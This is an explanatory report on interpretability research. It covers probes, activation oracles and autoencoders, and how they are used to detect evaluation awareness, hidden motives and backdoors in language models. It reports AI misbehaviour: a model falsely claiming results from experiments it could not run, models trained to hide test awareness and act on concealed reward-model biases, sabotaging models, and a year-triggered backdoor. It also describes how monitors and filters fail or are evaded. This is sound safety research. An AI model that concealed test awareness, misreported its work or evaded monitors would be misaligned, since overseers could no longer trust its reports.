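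One of these examples is a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. The descriptions labeled it a "reward-model scoring example", although nobody had mentioned grading. Much later, the model's written reasoning included a brief mention of the possibility that the whole scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test. This supports the reading but doesn't prove that the model already suspected a test at the earlier tokens.

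In the other example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no tool for running code, so the transcript alone proves that the report was false. According to the verbaliser's descriptions, the model was inventing the experiment. This matters to a developer because an invented result may need different training from a mistaken belief that the simulation had run. But the evidence that the model invented the experiment comes from the verbaliser, and the system card describes no steering experiment or other independent test of it.

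## Testing the reading tools where the hidden truth is known

Nobody can look up whether Claude suspected a test in a given conversation, so researchers could not check the readings in the previous section against the truth. Model organisms, like those used to test the lie detectors, make this check possible because researchers know which trait they trained into these models.

A model may represent a planted trait differently from one it acquired in ordinary training. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to keep one word secret. The word is active inside the model at the token where its answer begins, although it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor only has to look for concepts that don't belong there. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so no concept stands out in this way. Success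 with a model organism may therefore overstate what a tool can do elsewhere.

### A model that marks its answers when it recognises a test

Companies often track evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested, but this count can fall while awareness rises. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models about finished conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 percent of the tests, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of spontaneous mentions of testing fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6.

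Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite these figures as a reason to build a model that recognises tests without saying so but leaves a visible sign in its answers when it does. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned to use the sign, but its written reasoning also discussed at length whether to add it. The researchers therefore had another language model delete all such passages, and trained the Qwen model to prefer the edited versions.

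This worked well. Of 714 marked cases that a language model checked, at least 86 percent came with no mention of a test in the reasoning. The sign also responds to what the system prompt says about testing. In every column below, the system prompt tells the model that it is an X100:

| Prompts | Nothing said about evaluation | "Undergoing capability evaluation" | "Not currently being evaluated" |
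|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real users' chats | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks for agents | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The last row shows that the sign is a poor label for agents, because it rarely appears even when agents are told in the prompt that they are being evaluated. Elsewhere, it mainly indicates that the model has recognised an exam format, whereas safety researchers worry more about the model's suspicion of the user's purpose. When the original Qwen's reasoning mentioned that a prompt looked like a test question, the trained model marked 72.4 percent of its answers, compared with 16.5 percent otherwise. When the original suspected that the user was testing it, the trained model marked only 10.6 percent, compared with 23.7 percent otherwise.

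### Ten probes and two other tools

Donnelly and colleagues built all their tools on the original Qwen, so that none could learn to predict the sign. Four of the ten probes are contrast directions, each the difference in average activation between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that announce ordinary use. They trained the other six on the original model's reasoning, using the activation just before a sentence that mentions a test. These six probes target suspicion of the user's purpose, recognition of a test question, or either, with two training methods for each target.

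The Jacobian lens replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect to estimate which words an activation pushes the model towards. The researchers used it to compare the probabilities of words like "benchmark" and "customer". An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. Here, the question was whether the model believes it is being evaluated or deployed.

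The tools did best just before the model began to reason. Their AUROCs for predicting the sign at that point were:

| Tool | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast direction from 16 prompt pairs | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Best trained probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Best version of the Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
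| Best version of the activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and the last two sets contain harmful requests with added hints of a test. The BBH scores are misleading because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians of the three best tools fall to 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56. The researchers also tried 12 directions unrelated to testing. The 95th percentile of those directions' scores was 0.692, so the best probe did no better than an unrelated direction can by chance. The lens did slightly better, but its score is the highest among 22 versions tested on the same datasets.

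No tool found the trait reliably. Donnelly and colleagues report only AUROCs, with no thresholds or false positive rates. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a tool with an AUROC of 0.717 would catch about 20 percent of marked answers at a false positive rate of 5 percent, and 6 or 7 percent at 1 percent.

Their data also allow an estimate for a method that uses no activations, which is to run the original Qwen on the same prompt and check whether its reasoning mentions a test question. Across all 16 datasets, this would catch roughly 35 percent of the marked prompts, with a false positive rate of about 4 percent. The comparison with the tools in the table is rough, because the table scores them within each dataset, while much of this method's success comes from telling exam questions apart from other prompts.

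Label errors can't explain the poor results. On WildChat, the model left out the sign in 38 percent of answers even when the prompt announced an evaluation. If it did so equally often when it recognised a test by itself, a perfect detector would still have an AUROC of about 0.95. More likely, the extra training changed how the model represents testing, so tools built on the original model no longer match it. The results are strong evidence against reusing such tools after further training without rechecking them, but weaker evidence that the activations lack the information.

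The experiment also casts doubt on steering as a way to validate a reading, because it shows that a direction can influence a behaviour even when its reading doesn't predict that behaviour. The contrast direction in the table ranked WildChat prompts no better than chance, yet adding it to the activations raised the share of marked answers from 14.8 to 37.5 percent. Steering towards deployment lowered the share to 0.9 percent.

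### A planted motive and an auditor that usually fails

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, could help an auditor find a hidden motive. The model organism was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper claimed that reward models, which score answers during training, have 52 biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the organism to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

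The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the organism and, depending on the condition, use the natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. A run succeeded if the auditor's final report established that the organism had learned that its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs with the natural language autoencoder and in under 3 percent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the organism to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases but not for the motive that connected them.

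The researchers chose which layer to read using knowledge that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they read a layer two thirds of the way through, as they did for the autoencoders in their other tests, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the motive.

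The half of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions also started as a copy of the organism. It may therefore have taken the motive from what it had memorized of the invented paper rather than from the activation. This matters less when a description is used as a lead than when it is used to support a claim about what the model represented at that moment.

A success rate of 12 percent can be very useful if the auditor can recognise a correct answer. Successes add up over repeated runs just as false alarms add up over the steps of a task, so the chance of at least one success grows with the number of runs:

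| Independent runs | 3% per run | 12% per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | 26% | 72% |
| 20 | 46% | 92% |
| 50 | 78% | 99.8% |

In this case, anyone with the training data can easily check an answer. Auditors who searched the first part of it for "reward model" found the documents about the invented paper almost immediately. An operator could therefore run 20 audits, check every proposed motive and discard the wrong ones. Without a way to check, the operator would have about seven reports that missed the motive for each one that found it, and couldn't tell which to believe. More runs also help less if they all fail for the same reason, such as a badly chosen layer.

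These success rates come from a model that had a hidden motive, so they don't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. In another audit by Anthropic, a human auditor working with an automated agent correctly distinguished three models that sabotaged work from two benign ones. But the sabotaging models didn't try to hide the sabotage, and two benign models are far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

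### Predicting which change to a prompt matters

Karvonen and colleagues' system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in ordinary models, where nothing has been planted, and finds its causes by experiment. It samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, changing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

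In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short function that returns a random number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

Each experiment provides a claim that a particular edit changes the behaviour. We label the claim true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. With 30 responses to each version, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points, so the gap between the two limits keeps sampling noise from deciding many labels. The false claims are also plausible, since the agent thought each was worth testing.

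A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the original transcript and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In some conditions, it can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. It can't rerun or steer the model, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result it has to predict.

None of the three tools improved the predictor's predictions on either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. Each of the four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

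The predictor did use the tools' outputs. For the random-number function, the autoencoder's description of "a random integer between min and max" helped it recognise that the parameter names were the cause. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out such gains.

The tools usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but they almost never connected the two. A language model that checked the autoencoder's descriptions found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6 percent of the true claims.

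Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information for causal claims, and that researchers may have to study the model's weights or the circuits that connect its parts. This is plausible because an activation comes from a single run, whereas a causal claim compares that run with one on a different prompt. For example, Gemma's activations can represent the name "max" whether or not the name causes the mistake. Alternatively, the activations may contain the information, and the tools may need better training or better questions to extract it.

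### What this means for system cards

In its system cards, Anthropic uses these tools mainly to describe what a model believed, not to predict the effect of an edit. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues argue that such descriptions often imply a cause anyway. For example, a report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate reassures readers only if they infer that the model would not have bypassed them otherwise. They conclude that causal claims based on tool outputs are only "suggestive evidence" and that developers should ideally verify them by changing the prompt or the activations.

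They see two reasons why the tools might do better in system cards. A model may represent sophisticated misconduct, such as deceiving a grader, more clearly than a small coding mistake. Investigators also tend to concentrate on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE. These explanations are possible, but they aren't evidence that the tools work in system cards.

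Another defence is that the tools only need to suggest ideas for people to check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four case studies from the natural language autoencoder paper, including the Claude model that answered English questions in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the autoencoder was necessary, although the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and may have included hints.

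### What a reading has to beat

These tests compare the tools with different alternatives, the most obvious of which is reading the transcript. In CHIVE, the tools added nothing to what a reader could learn from the transcript. In the search for the planted motive, they did add something beyond reading and questioning, since the auditors without the autoencoder could also read the model's responses and question it. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards lack this comparison, so readers can't tell how much of a conclusion came from the activations. They recommend stating which information was visible in the transcript and which came only from a tool.

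Models trained to predict their own behaviour didn't do better than an outside reader either. After training on CHIVE's experiments, two Qwen models predicted how edits would affect their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. In another test, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model learned to predict its own from the same training data. There was no sign that either model could use information about itself that an outsider lacked.

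Sampling is harder to beat because researchers can use it to answer CHIVE's questions directly. For example, they can change parameter names and collect 30 responses to see whether the new names prevent a mistake. Reading activations is more valuable when no clean experiment exists, such as when researchers want to know whether Claude refused a request because it suspected a test.

A tool that adds no accuracy may still save effort, as linear probes do, but the natural language autoencoder hardly saves any here. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the predictor could request up to 160 descriptions per claim, for a total of about 80,000 tokens. Thirty 500-token responses to the edited prompt would be enough to answer the question and would take only 15,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about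 10,000 tokens. Training the autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B also took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the preparatory stage.

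## What research papers may conclude from a successful probe

If a probe predicts a label well on new examples, the activations contain information about that label. Researchers often go further and write that a model "represents" a property or that one of its components "computes" it. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and concluded that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports.

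### The ladder of causal claims

The comparison uses a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed to classify causal questions. Applied to a model's refusals, its rungs are:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | A probe can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Edits at this layer affect refusals under the tested conditions |
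| Counterfactual | Would a particular change have made the model refuse this one jailbreak? | For this prompt, the change would have caused a refusal |

Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't support a stronger one. For example, a probe might predict refusals very well even though editing the activations it reads would have no effect on whether the model refuses. This could happen if an earlier layer detects a dangerous topic, and that detection leads to the refusal by one route and leaves a trace in the probed activations by another.

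A researcher can run a prompt twice with identical settings and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without extra supervision, which therefore seems too pessimistic for a single edit. It is harder to show that the edit changed only the intended concept, or that no other component could have had the same effect.

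### Who rated the claims

Language models rated the claims, with Claude Opus 4.5 producing the main ratings under human oversight. People defined the rungs, reviewed worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers, in which 84 percent needed no correction. A claim counted as overstated if its wording was on a higher rung than its method, as was the case for 99 of 185 claims (53.5 percent). One further claim was excluded because it was conceptual and had no method to rate.

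Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all the claims again with a fixed prompt. The share they judged overstated ranged from 34.4 percent for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6 percent for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 gave 41.9 percent, almost 12 points less than in the main ratings. All seven agreed on whether a claim was overstated in only 48 percent of cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

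alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

It was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung. The second figure is below the 0.6 minimum the researchers set in advance.

Much of the disagreement is probably about words. The raters' instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, so a probing paper that says a model encodes something counts as overclaiming by two rungs. But Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, and Barez and colleagues accept "P is encoded" as a proper conclusion from a probe. The raters also treated "may encode" like "encodes", and could count "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit does the same thing. After the researchers reclassified 12 claims that were overstated only because of such conventions, the share of overstated claims fell to 47 percent.

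The audit is therefore good evidence that the field's language is easy to misread, but weak evidence about what researchers believe they have shown. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as a sign that the findings are unreliable. One of their two examples of wording that matches the evidence is Kramár and colleagues' study of Gemini's misuse filter, which reports how well probes perform and makes no claims about how the model works.

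### A property the model never uses

Suppose a model sorts customers' messages into complaints and other messages, and its activation at one layer consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for complaints and −1 for everything else. The second is left over from earlier processing and reflects spelling. It averages 1 for British spelling and −1 for American spelling, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The later layers use only the first number, and the model outputs "complaint" if that number is above zero.

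A probe with weights (0, 1) reads only the second number in the activation, and it identifies the spelling correctly in 95 percent of messages. But changing that number never changes the model's answer, so a paper would be wrong to conclude that the model uses spelling to recognise complaints.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense, with models trained on tasks that didn't. Probes read the property about equally well in both groups.

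### Ruling out a probe that memorises

A flexible probe with enough training data can also learn labels by heart. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and kept that label in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a verb, for instance. Such labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe has to memorise which word has which label. They then calculated

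selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

For ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results were:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network probe's 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo because the same probe does almost as well on random labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels, to 16.6 points and left its accuracy on real labels almost unchanged. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy, but perhaps only because a probe can identify individual words more easily there, so the comparison between layers is also less clear.

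*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a weakness in selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones. The paper's own probing method reached 74.5 percent on random labels, only about 20 points less than on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Activations can help a probe predict random labels, because they identify the word and the word determines the label. The measure is based on the assumption that they can't.

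The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the control probes by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes relied on more than position.

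The spelling probe would pass a well-chosen control task, because the activation does contain information about spelling. Researchers have to change the activation to find out whether the model uses that information.

### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from a model's activations and measured how its behaviour changed. For a probe with a single direction w, the removal is

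new activation = activation − (activation·w / |w|²) × w

In the spelling example, this sets the second number to zero and changes none of the model's answers.

Real models often spread a property over many directions. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe, removed what it read, trained another on the remainder, and repeated this until the best probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They tested whether BERT, an early language model from Google, could still predict words. As a comparison, they removed the same number of random directions:

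| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Broad word class (noun, verb and so on) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The evidence that BERT uses word classes is good, because removing them reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Accuracy also recovered when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct word classes and retrained the later part of the model, which suggests that the removal hadn't destroyed much else.

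"Amnesic Probing" also concludes that grammatical roles are important for BERT's word predictions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The experiment removed 738 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 would have made BERT's word accuracy collapse.

A probe can read from BERT's activations whether a word starts a phrase, but BERT doesn't seem to use this property when it can see the word it has to predict. When it had to guess a hidden word, as in its training, removing the property lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions. A property can therefore be useless for one task and slightly useful for another. BERT may also have used the property at an earlier layer.

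Removing information from a model's activations tests whether that information is necessary for a behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because another pathway may supply it, as Barez and colleagues point out. For example, if either of two components can provide an answer, only removing both changes the behaviour. The removal may also have been incomplete, so researchers should train a new probe afterwards to check whether any of the information remains, as *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) advises.

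### Pushing along the direction

Steering tests whether a change in the activations is sufficient to change behaviour. In the spelling example, adding any multiple of (0, 1) has no effect, which correctly suggests that the later layers do not use that direction.

The result can mislead if the probe has learned a mixture of features. Suppose most of the complaints in its training data had British spelling. Both numbers in the activation would then help predict the spelling, and the probe might learn the direction (0.6, 0.8). If a message in American spelling isn't a complaint and has the activation (−1, −1), adding twice the probe's direction gives (0.2, 0.6), and the model now answers "complaint". A researcher could easily conclude that the model uses spelling, although only the change in the first number affected the answer. The steering experiments on Claude's awareness of being tested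 have the same problem.

Removing the mixed direction would also change some answers, so both tests can lead the researcher to identify the wrong property. To tell the two properties apart, the researcher needs examples in which British and American messages are equally likely to be complaints.

Activation patching is a gentler kind of intervention that copies a value from one prompt to another. If prompt A has the property and prompt B doesn't, the researcher calculates

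new activation for B = activation for B + ((activation for A − activation for B)·w / |w|²) × w

Patching along the probe's direction replaces prompt B's value with prompt A's and leaves everything else unchanged. Steering, by contrast, can push an activation to a value that no real prompt produces. If patching makes B's output more like A's, something in that direction affects behaviour. Joshi and colleagues warn against calling it "the" mechanism, however, because other components may be able to produce the same change.

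### Attention heads that passed three tests and failed the fourth

The attention step in each layer has several parallel parts, called heads. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether individual heads carry an instruction such as "add" that would still work in a different prompt. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

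Five attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B looked like an excellent candidate for a mechanism specific to clock-time questions. Switching them off made the correct answer to those questions about 6.5 times less likely on average, compared with at most about 1.6 times for any other kind of question. Simple probes on these heads could identify which kind of question the model was answering. Restoring the leading head's original activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage.

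The last test copied that head's activation from a prompt asking the model to add times into one asking it to subtract them. If the head carries the instruction to add, the patch should make the sum more likely. The sum's log probability rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a prompt that required the same calculation as the target prompt. The patch had therefore moved general context rather than an instruction to add.

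Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the tests of necessity, decoding and repair. All eight failed this transfer test. In Mistral 7B, restoring one head repaired all of the damage on date questions, but moving its activation to another prompt changed the score by only 0.001.

These results show that passing the first three tests doesn't guarantee transfer, but they don't rule out that the heads carry a portable instruction. To check the method, Quirke added a direction already known to carry a task. This raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The transfer tests also used prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite task, so the method may be unable to detect a portable instruction in those tests even if one exists.

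The full test also covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and most effects for individual heads are reported without margins of error. A model could spread an instruction over many heads, so moving one wouldn't be enough. The failure is evidence against the claim that one head holds a reusable "add" instruction, but the weaker claim that Qwen needs these five heads for clock times still stands.

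### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if it specifies a result that would disprove it, reproducible if it holds up in repeated tests and on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive if researchers can use it to forecast what will happen in cases that nobody has tried.

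Their example is a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that becomes active before the model chooses a masculine word could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from a profession. The training data can't distinguish the two, but new sentences can:

| Sentence about | Prediction if the neuron means "doctor" | Prediction if it means "male" |
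|---|---|---|
| a female doctor | active | inactive |
| a male nurse | inactive | active |

Negated sentences tested truth probes by separating truth from a property that had always accompanied it. Researchers who write down their predictions before running such a test can't adjust their interpretation to fit the result.

Lee and colleagues rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and probing's rating for reproducibility seems generous. Lee and colleagues expect a reproducible interpretation to hold on unfamiliar inputs, but the hallucination classifiers that Vaddi and Vaddi tested did little better than chance on new subjects.

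Because of such problems, Barez and colleagues consider probes most useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers then test by steering or patching. Researchers can use a probe to show that information is present, compare layers or find cases that deserve a closer look, but they shouldn't base claims about a model's alignment or safety on it. Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to report whether a result holds across training runs and different splits of the data.

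This advice is sensible for scientific claims, but it is stricter than necessary for a paper that claims only that a probe predicts a label, provided the paper makes that limit clear and tests the probe on suitable data.

### When a correlation is enough

A probe used as a filter can catch a behaviour without detecting its cause. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a model with a planted trigger. The model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a hidden harmful policy when it gave 2024. The probe's direction came from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. The data used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the probe detected triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

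The researchers who built this probe suggested that the model's activations with and without the trigger were so far apart that many directions would separate them. The probe may therefore not have detected anything about danger. An operator could still use it to catch that model misbehaving, but it might not work on a model that had become dangerous in some other way.

Some researchers extend this argument to interpretability as a whole. They take the pragmatic view that a method is good if it succeeds on a well-chosen practical task, whether or not it reveals a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task gives little reason to expect success on another unless the evidence rules out explanations for the success that apply only to the first task.

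Suppose a filter flags requests containing a phrase that occurs in 90 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless requests. As long as these shares stay the same, the filter catches 90 percent of attacks with a 1 percent false positive rate, and the operator has no practical reason to care that the phrase doesn't make a request dangerous. If attackers learn to avoid the phrase and only 10 percent of attacks still contain it, the detection rate falls to 10 percent. The false positive rate stays at 1 percent, so a test on harmless requests wouldn't reveal the drop in detection.

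An attacker might find it harder to evade a probe that reads information the model needs to carry out a harmful request, because suppressing that information would also make the model's help worse. This is a reason to test filters with removal and patching too. But a direction that affects behaviour can still be a poor detector, as the contrast direction for evaluation awareness was on WildChat, so the operator has to measure the detection rate on new attacks even if the probe passes every causal test.
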